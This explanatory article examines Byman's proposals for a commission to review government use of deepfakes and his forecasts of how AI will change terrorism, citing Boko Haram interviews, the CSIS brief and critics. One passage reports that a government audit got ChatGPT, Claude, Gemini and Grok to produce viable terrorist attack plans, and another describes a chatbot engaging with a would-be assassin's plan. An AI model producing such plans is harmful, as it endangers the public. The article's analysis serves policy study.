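The audience would be enormous, because the video has to reach ordinary people in R to hurt the leader's popularity, and from there it would spread to everyone else with subtitles or automatic translation. A retired US officer told the authors, "You can't control it." They contrast this with a faked conversation between two Russian security chiefs, leaked only to Vladimir Putin. Few people would see it, but Putin's reaction might affect millions.

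The deepfake might lead people in R to protest and be shot. The leader might lash out at them, at the neighbour or at the country behind the video, and a successor could be worse than the current leader. The authors think a deepfake makes little sense here if R is likely to retaliate with its own fakes or with force.

The legal answer depends on whether a war has started. In peacetime, the principle of sovereignty protects governmental functions such as elections and national security from outside interference, while the principle of non-intervention forbids coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide freely. The authors think the boasting video would probably count as propaganda and breach neither. But if the Western government meant it to have even an indirect coercive effect in R, most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a compilation of views on how international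 law applies to cyber operations, would call it unlawful intervention. The government might defend the video as a countermeasure, but experts disagree about whether a state can take countermeasures on another's behalf.

Once fighting begins, the law forbids perfidy, which is deception that abuses an enemy's trust in legal protection, but permits ruses, which mislead the enemy without abusing that trust. The *Manual*'s example of perfidy is an email inviting enemy forces to meet a Red Cross representative when the real plan is an ambush. Ruses include decoys, camouflage and fake orders that seem to come from the enemy's own side. A deepfake of a general ordering a retreat would normally be lawful, while a deepfake of a Red Cross official offering safe passage into an ambush would not. The boasting video offers nobody protection, so it isn't perfidious. Armies must also take constant care to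 spare civilians, a requirement that is harder to meet with a video meant for a whole population.

A deepfake targeting a head of government calls for the strictest approval. A retired American officer said presidents think about precedent, while their subordinates tend to focus on objectives.

The goal seems easier to defend, since an invasion is certainly an immediate threat. The study reports that the experts largely accepted such a threat as a reason for using a deepfake, along with retaliation in kind and teaching the public about deepfakes. But R has not released its fakes yet, so the Western government would be going first, and the technology executive who supported retaliation also wanted a policy of no first use. Retaliation is questionable in any case. The 2023 report, which shares two authors with this study, advised democracies not to answer deepfake propaganda in kind.

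The last question, and perhaps the most damaging, is whether the video could be traced. The suspects would be obvious. If investigators traced it, R could dismiss genuine footage of its later atrocities as more Western fabrication, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

Given these answers, the government should not release the video. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian do not give a verdict on the scenario, nor do they rank or weight the questions. Officials could answer all seven honestly, find that most of the answers weigh against the deepfake, and still approve it because the threat seemed grave enough.

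### Who would decide

The three authors would give the decision to a deepfake equities commission, which would start from the presumption that the government should not use deepfakes. A senior NSC director would chair it, with one representative each from the Departments of Defense, Justice, State and Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It might also include someone from civil society with a security clearance, to represent the public. The 2023 article proposed including the Commerce Department to consider how social media companies would react, but the later proposal leaves it out.

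The agency that wants the deepfake would describe its content, its expected effect, and the likely damage at home and among allies if the truth came out. The other agencies would examine the legal and diplomatic consequences and ask whether an established method could achieve the same effect. The president would then have to approve any use. In time the government might approve some categories of deepfake in advance, and during a war the president might delegate the decision to the defence secretary or another senior official.

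Requiring presidential approval would be a change for the military. Major John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2023, noted that US law treats clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. He thought this probably exempts deepfakes in support of a military campaign from the covert action statute, which requires a president to approve secret operations. The former White House lawyer among the six experts disagreed with the proposal, saying that if a president had already approved a covert action, the CIA alone should decide whether to use deepfakes in it.

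The safeguard also depends on the president's caution. Willis (2026), in *Trump drops 'absolutely sickening' AI troop video*, reported that Donald Trump had posted an AI-generated video of American service members kneeling in prayer. The video was not an operation against an adversary, and the commission would not have reviewed it, but a president who shares synthetic video casually may not be strict when making the final decision on deepfakes that others propose.

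### Objections and replies

Six interviews can show a range of informed opinion but cannot establish a consensus, especially since the authors chose the experts. The evidence for the three acceptable reasons is particularly thin, because the study quotes only one or two people in support of each. Subrahmanian said on the podcast that one expert opposed deepfakes under more or less any circumstances. The interviews are useful for exposing practical problems, such as the difficulty of confining a video to one audience.

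The VEP is also an odd model for accountability. Byman and his 2023 co-authors call it "murky" and say most of what outsiders know comes from a single document published in 2017. Nobody outside the government can tell how often the VEP leads to disclosure. The 2024 study recommends a publicly stated procedure even where individual cases are secret, but publishing it would not tell citizens whether the commission ever refuses a request.

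A more serious worry is that review will make deepfakes respectable. Officials may not bother to make a request they know is forbidden, but a commission gives them somewhere to send it. When Lostri asked whether a committee could act quickly enough in a crisis, Byman replied that bureaucracies speed up as they build precedents. He gave the example of the targeted killing of terrorist leaders, where decisions were at first rare and high-level but became, "for better or worse", fairly routine. His reply is reasonable on speed, but it strengthens the worry about respectability, because the same process turns a rare exception into normal practice.

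Byman and his co-authors defend the commission on the grounds that a ban would not hold. Byman said they were wary of absolutes but also sceptical that deepfakes should be a regular tool. Subrahmanian thought it unwise to give them up unless adversaries did the same, and he worried most about officials with a day or two to complete a mission, who might use a deepfake without thinking further. Nobody has evidence on whether a ban would stop most uses or leave individual agencies to improvise. A commission is clearly better than improvisation, but if a ban would stop most uses, the commission might permit more deepfakes than it prevented.

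Delay is a problem for truthful messages too. Small Wars Journal's *What Strategy Demands from Influence Practitioners* (2026) opens with an imagined officer whose truthful exposé has waited more than 72 hours for approval while an enemy deepfake gets three million views. Approving such messages faster is the obvious remedy, and it would also reduce the temptation to fake something.

Byman concedes that secrecy may fail. An official might boast six months later about how the government fooled Putin, or better detectors might expose an old fake in a year or two. He also has not settled who should represent the American people, since no agency is responsible for the public's trust in what it hears. He agrees with Lostri that the process could cover all deliberate disinformation, but he and his co-authors concentrated on deepfakes because the technology is new and potentially powerful.

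In 2024 Reuters revealed that the Pentagon had secretly used fake social media accounts to discredit China's Covid vaccine, which the World Health Organization considered safe and effective. A commission that reviewed only deepfakes might never have seen the plan, even though fake tweets about a vaccine could do as much harm as a fake video.

### What the United States and its allies have done

The 2024 study cites leaked documents as evidence that the US military may want deepfakes, but Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees the country's commando forces, had already asked for them in an unclassified notice to contractors. The Intercept (2023) called this a nearly unprecedented case of a government openly seeking deepfakes for offensive use.

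The US military had already used simple deepfakes. In 2022 Meta and Twitter removed a propaganda network run by US Central Command, and according to The Intercept (2024), some of its fake accounts had AI-generated profile pictures. The network attracted little attention until its exposure embarrassed the Pentagon. By 2024 the Joint Special Operations Command, part of SOCOM, wanted much better personas of people who do not exist, with photographs good enough for government identification and "selfie videos" against matching fake backgrounds. In its request, the command mentioned gathering information from public online forums.

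Byman told The Intercept that this reflected a basic tension, because much of the government needs the public to believe it while other parts have the job of deceiving people. He worried that the United States would look hypocritical and that some Americans would become more suspicious of official information. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute went further, saying the technology had no legitimate use except deception and that American interest would embolden other militaries. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reported that a special operations leader also warned in August 2026 that such deception threatened future operations and made a large conflict more likely.

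The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a later SOCOM wish list, covering the next five to seven years, that still includes offensive deepfakes and adds AI agents to run influence operations at greater scale. A spokesman replied that humans would oversee these systems and that the operations do not target the American public. It is harder to promise that the operations will not reach Americans. These documents show what SOCOM wants to buy, but they do not establish that it has used a deepfake video in an operation.

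Tramazzo thinks that in peacetime the damage to American credibility outweighs any benefit from deepfakes, but that the military should develop them to deceive enemy forces in armed conflict. Limiting deepfakes to war is a clearer rule than seven unweighted questions, and it fits the legal distinction between ruses and perfidy. But it does not remove the danger to the public at home. In one of his examples, a president like Zelenskyy agrees in advance that deepfakes of him may appear on the news after his death. Those deepfakes could hardly avoid influencing the country's own population, a use that all six experts in the 2024 study rejected.

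The most likely recent case of a democracy using deepfake video is the fake Evin Prison footage. Fittarelli and colleagues attribute the network behind it, without direct proof, to an Israeli agency or its contractor. In August 2025 the same network shared a video in which AI versions of three Iranian singers turned a well-known protest song into a call for revolution. All three live in Iran and have spent time in prison, and one, Toomaj Salehi, had received a death sentence that a court later overturned. The video had 466 views on YouTube when the researchers checked. A reviewer who considered whom the fake might harm and whether it was likely to achieve anything would have had good reason to stop it.

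No government appears to have announced a deepfakes equities process by late 2026, although a secret one could exist. The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* describes a plan to test tools for detecting harmful deepfakes, but the plan does not cover the government's own use of deepfakes. In December 2025 the Pentagon restored the name "psychological operations" for its influence work and ordered officials to revise the governing instruction to match, according to the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations*. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon's rules for AI in public affairs call for human approval of AI-generated material and for disclosure when staff use AI to make or edit images. But the Department of Defense instruction containing those rules expressly excludes everything outside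 public affairs, including psychological operations.

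## How does Byman expect AI to change terrorism and counterterrorism?

Byman's work on deepfakes is mostly about governments, but in July 2026 he and Subrahmanian published a CSIS policy brief on terrorist groups, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. They expect AI to strengthen existing trends, such as lone-actor violence, decentralised organisation and online propaganda, rather than create new forms of terrorism. They also expect it to help governments pursue terrorists, at some risk to privacy and civil liberties.

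### Why terrorists innovate slowly

The argument starts with the consequences of failure for a terrorist group. If a new type of bomb doesn't explode, the group has wasted scarce materials and embarrassed itself, and testing the bomb may have exposed its members to surveillance. Simple weapons, meanwhile, work well enough. According to the brief, guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

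Byman and Subrahmanian expect terrorists to rely on commercial and open-source AI rather than develop advanced systems of their own, because terrorists adopt technology once other people have proved it. The 9/11 attackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism. Islamic State used ordinary social media better than most governments did, largely because of its younger members. In 2023, Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab.

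The record of earlier warnings gives this view some support. In 2009 President Barack Obama warned that al-Qaeda wanted to launch cyberattacks on the United States, but nobody has since confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. During those years, terrorists found new ways to carry out attacks with knives and vehicles.

If AI makes it easier to try something new, though, terrorist groups may do so more often than their history suggests. They rarely innovate, partly because they have few experts and because experiments are dangerous. AI can supply some of the missing expertise. According to the brief, this is among AI's greatest benefits to such groups.

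### Propaganda, fraud and planning

Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to have some of its most important effects on propaganda and recruitment. A group that once needed translators, designers and a distribution network can now produce text, images and video in many languages, with different versions for people angry about religion, immigration or the government.

Islamic State's Afghan branch, Islamic State in Khorasan Province (IS-K), has reportedly run AI courses for its propagandists since 2023. It made deepfake news bulletins after the March 2024 attack on Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow. After an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, that May, another video had a synthetic anchorman read the news. According to the brief, such newsreaders help video makers avoid identification and capture, since no real narrator has to appear. This is a more modest use of deepfakes than the false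 orders and fabricated atrocities in the 2023 report, since it protects propagandists without necessarily making anyone believe their propaganda.

Most terrorist propaganda fails, and the brief notes that social media companies have far more AI expertise than the groups they try to block. Groups also differ in how much they need AI. In the Lawfare podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Tricia Bacon of American University compared IS-K with al-Shabaab in Somalia. Al-Shabaab already has an effective propaganda operation in four languages, while IS-K uses AI more often because it wants to reach new audiences.

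Fakes may do more harm in the hours after an attack, when facts are unclear. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, amateur investigators online falsely named a university student, Sunil Tripathi, as a suspect, and the claim spread widely without AI. Terrorists could now add to such confusion with fabricated atrocities, exaggerated casualties or false claims of responsibility. They often want to provoke a government or community into overreacting, so a fake might work even if people believe it only until the first reprisal.

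In the brief, Byman also expects more fraud, including fake charities, forged documents and convincing scam messages. This may matter a good deal because many groups need money more urgently than exotic weapons. But terrorists are generally worse at fraud than professional criminals, and banks and governments are getting better at tracking money.

Byman and Subrahmanian think the most socially significant effect may be on radicalisation. People have often joined extremist movements through friends, relatives or a persuasive recruiter. A chatbot could partly fill that role by confirming someone's grievances, answering doubts and keeping the conversation going for months. The two authors worry about this particularly in the United States, where the most persistent threat often comes from individuals and small cells. An al-Qaeda affiliate has reportedly offered a guide to radicalising recruits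 with chatbots, but the brief contains no example of anyone recruited by a terrorist group's chatbot. Chatbots unconnected to such groups can also encourage violence. Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested at Windsor Castle carrying a crossbow in 2021, had talked to an AI "girlfriend" about his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II.

AI can also help with planning, for example by researching targets, translating documents and organising information that is already online. India's National Investigation Agency reportedly alleged in May 2026 that the main suspect in a Delhi bombing had consulted YouTube and ChatGPT about explosives. The brief warns that guardrails, the restrictions companies build into their models, offer limited protection because many freely available models have few or none. It counts 368,944 text-generating models on one popular site, but that total includes every such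 model there, whether or not it would be useful to a terrorist.

Violence is hard to carry out even with good advice. Attackers panic, make mistakes and run into practical problems, and a complex operation needs money, experience and people who trust one another. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, but they don't expect a surge in sophisticated attacks.

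### Biological attack

The brief treats attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or materials separately because a single successful attack could kill so many people. The most immediate concern it identifies is a drone attack on a site that holds such materials. It also acknowledges that AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen or solve problems in the laboratory, where advanced models already outperform highly trained experts on some narrow tasks.

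Byman and Subrahmanian still think a large biological attack is unlikely, for practical and political reasons. An attacker needs materials, a laboratory and hands-on skill, and something that works in a simulation may fail in practice. Most terrorist groups also want to change a government's behaviour or win supporters, and an epidemic might kill the people they claim to represent. Even Islamic State has a constituency it would not want to infect.

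Attackers who want society to collapse don't have that restraint. The brief therefore describes cults and the people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who act mainly out of hatred of society at large, as a greater concern. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and engineers among its members, sought biological weapons and released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bacon told Byman that she worried about cases like Aum with today's AI, because the group already had the intent and some scientific ability. She was much less concerned about al-Shabaab, which doesn't seem to want or need such weapons.

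Juelich, who leads international security work at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, thinks this puts too much weight on apocalyptic cults. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State have both tried to make chemical or biological weapons. Former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told her that its leaders had apparently discussed biological weapons, though these seemed out of reach. The leaders agreed on acquiring one, because possession alone would give them leverage, but disagreed about releasing it. This is a good objection to the political half of the brief's argument, because a group can want a weapon it does not intend to use. She considers a chemical attack more realistic than a biological one for now.

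*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* illustrates why a small probability can justify what the brief calls "sustained vigilance". It supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a fairly complex pathogen, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 1.5% to almost 10%. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. These estimates depend on the assumed increase in ability, which people disagree about.

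### State sponsors and counterterrorism

A state could give a terrorist group AI help and later deny it. The brief focuses on Iran, which has capable intelligence and cyber services, many allied armed groups and, during a war with the United States and Israel, strong reasons to use them. Iran could help its partners find weaknesses in a target or run disinformation campaigns. But states usually want to avoid direct retaliation, and a sponsor may not want its partners to develop abilities it cannot control, so Byman and Subrahmanian expect limited support rather than help with mass killing. Their expectation is reasonable, but the brief gives no example of Iran supplying AI to such a group.

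Governments can use AI to look for suspicious purchases, travel and payments, or to connect records held by different agencies. AI systems can transcribe a phone call, translate it and assign the speaker a threat score. They can also track vehicles in drone and satellite images and find social media posts that recruit for a terrorist group.

Somalia shows both the benefit and the danger. Bacon had recently visited Mogadishu, where the government has installed cameras that use AI to monitor vehicles, number plates and drivers. She said the cameras had greatly reduced al-Shabaab's ability to use car bombs in the city. An intense American air campaign has also put the group under pressure, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement is due to the cameras. The government was also about to start monitoring Somali-language social media. Bacon warned that such tools do not stay confined to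 counterterrorism, and that the Somali government was already using its new abilities for political repression.

Democracies face this problem too, and even an honest government will accuse innocent people if it relies on predictions. Suppose 100 people in a population of ten million are planning attacks, and a system identifies 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will find 99 plotters and flag about 100,000 innocent people. About one in a thousand of the people it flags would be dangerous, and existing systems are probably less accurate than this.

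The brief warns that automation bias can weaken human review as a safeguard. This bias is the tendency to defer to a computer's answer even when the evidence is weak. An official who clears someone with a high threat score may also be blamed if that person later attacks. Byman and Subrahmanian think the misuse of AI in the name of counterterrorism may be one of the greatest long-term dangers.

Their five recommendations are:

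1. Independent experts, under government oversight, should audit companies' claims about AI counterterrorism systems.
2. Governments and AI companies should set up permanent arrangements for sharing information, assessing threats and handling crises.
3. Governments should support rigorous testing of AI's chemical and biological abilities. Companies should have some obligation to build guardrails, and an independent body should test them and help improve them rather than punish the companies.
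4. Surveillance and prediction systems need transparent oversight, judicial review and ways to hold officials accountable.
5. Analysts should avoid assuming that technology determines how much terrorism there is, since grievances, conflict and bad government also matter.

The brief's recommendations don't quite match its forecast. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to help mainly with ordinary terrorism, yet the only guardrails they specifically recommend concern biological and chemical agents. They also describe freely downloadable models as a serious weakness but propose no remedy.

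### Gradual or sharp change

Juelich's research on Boko Haram is the strongest challenge to the brief. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. They told her that both main factions used AI to identify captured weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Each faction had a specialist unit that questioned the models and passed the answers to commanders. Operatives linked to Islamic State came to train selected leaders.

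That is much more organised than the opportunistic use that Byman and Subrahmanian describe. They argue that fragmented groups under pressure struggle to use advanced technology, but Boko Haram, which is split into rival factions and under military attack, apparently built a system for using AI. But models gave wrong answers or refused requests, and some members died while experimenting with explosives, although it is unclear whether the AI's advice was at fault.

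Juelich did not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's attacks and does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The study relies on the recollections of former members, and those who were enthusiastic about AI may credit it for improvements that came from better training or more experience. But many of them described dedicated staff, laptops and paid subscriptions, which is good evidence that the group valued AI.

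Juelich says she conducted the interviews for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) in summer 2025 and early 2026. They cover AI use from 2023 to about the middle of 2025, so AI companies have replied that their safeguards have improved since then. But she also reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks. This weakens the companies' reply, but it does not establish that a beginner could carry out such a plan, and Byman and Subrahmanian expect most of the difficulty to be in carrying it out.

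On the podcast, Byman asked whether AI was making terrorists perhaps 20% better at what they already did, or whether it would define an era as dynamite had. Bacon thought the change was largely incremental, with improvements of 5 or 10%, maybe 20%, in some activities at some organisations. Both speakers' figures are impressions. Bacon thought groups founded in the age of AI might develop much faster because they would have no old habits to overcome.

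Juelich agreed that most gains so far were gradual, but argued that they could lead a group to a larger leap. Former members told her that Islamic State West Africa Province, one of the Boko Haram factions, had long experimented with arming drones. It had used the internet and foreign help, but AI supplied the specific answers that finally made the project work. Armed drones were new to this group, though not to warfare, and she worried that people set the bar for a "new capability" far too high.

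The brief's claim that AI will not create new forms of terrorism is consistent with the drone example, because armed drones already existed. But chemical and biological weapons also exist already, so the claim would still be true if AI helped a group get one for the first time. That makes the claim less reassuring than it sounds. The brief's forecast that skills will improve only modestly is more useful.

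Evidence about that forecast is skewed towards what outsiders can see, because terrorists publish propaganda but keep their planning private. Byman made the related point to Juelich and Bacon that many experts in the field built their skills studying social media, which shapes what they look for. In December, as Lawfare's foreign policy editor, he wrote in a note introducing Juelich's article there that terrorist groups were eagerly turning to AI "for far more than propaganda". The note gives violence more prominence than the July brief did, but it introduces someone else's argument, so it is not a retraction of the brief.

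Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, agrees with Byman and Subrahmanian that conventional attacks are the more likely danger. But in *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense in September 2026, he disagrees about how much worse those attacks could get. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts five deaths, with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He also compares the San Bernardino attack, which killed 14, with the 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

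Four chosen attacks cannot show how much AI would contribute. The Paris attackers had an organisation behind them, which a chatbot can't easily replace. The Oklahoma City comparison is stronger because a very small group did so much damage, although military training helped them. Brobst also cites the January 2025 Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas, which law enforcement described as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises research that found a significant increase during 2025 in plots involving commercial AI tools. But terrorists will use AI more as everyone else does, so a rising count of such plots doesn't show whether their attacks are getting deadlier.

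Brobst wants AI companies to take conventional weapons as seriously as CBRN weapons, which would fill the gap in the brief's recommendations. He also wants them to help police identify suspicious accounts, even when users have not broken the rules. That would produce the kind of false accusations that Byman and Subrahmanian fear, unless companies and police applied a strict threshold.

Harvard's Belfer Center published a more pessimistic analysis in October. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack has happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have led to it. They make nine falsifiable predictions. Stephen Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that "major" means more than 50 deaths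 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway, which did not threaten civilisation, would easily meet that threshold.

Casper expects the model involved to be either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a poorly safeguarded model that a company runs itself. The prediction is fairly safe because it excludes only well-safeguarded company-run models, but it gives individual developers' choices more weight than the CSIS brief does. The pre-mortem uses current evidence to describe an event that has not happened, so it is more useful for identifying weak points than for estimating their likelihood. It is also not independent of the Boko Haram study, because Juelich worked on both.

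Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute about Islamic State, fall between these positions. They find that AI makes the worst cases more severe but only moderately worsens more likely ones, such as propaganda and planning. Small gains can still compound into large effects over time. Their view seems closest to the evidence so far. A group that becomes 10% better at finding recruits, raising money and planning attacks may become considerably more dangerous overall.

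### Violence against AI

AI may also give people a reason for violence. *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article, argues that opposition to the rapid spread of AI may be producing grievances that don't fit familiar terrorist categories. It describes a shooting in Indianapolis, where someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who had supported a data centre in his district. A note under his doormat read "No Data Centers". In San Francisco, according to HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention*, a man allegedly attacked OpenAI's chief executive with a Molotov cocktail and then went to the company's headquarters with incendiary materials and an anti-AI manifesto.

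In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, an October analysis for CSIS, McCabe (2026) compares the record of such violence with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. The terrorist Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", spent 17 years sending and planting bombs in a campaign against industrial society, but he acted alone. The Indianapolis and San Francisco cases do not amount to an organised movement either, and most people who oppose data centres or fear AI are not involved in violence.
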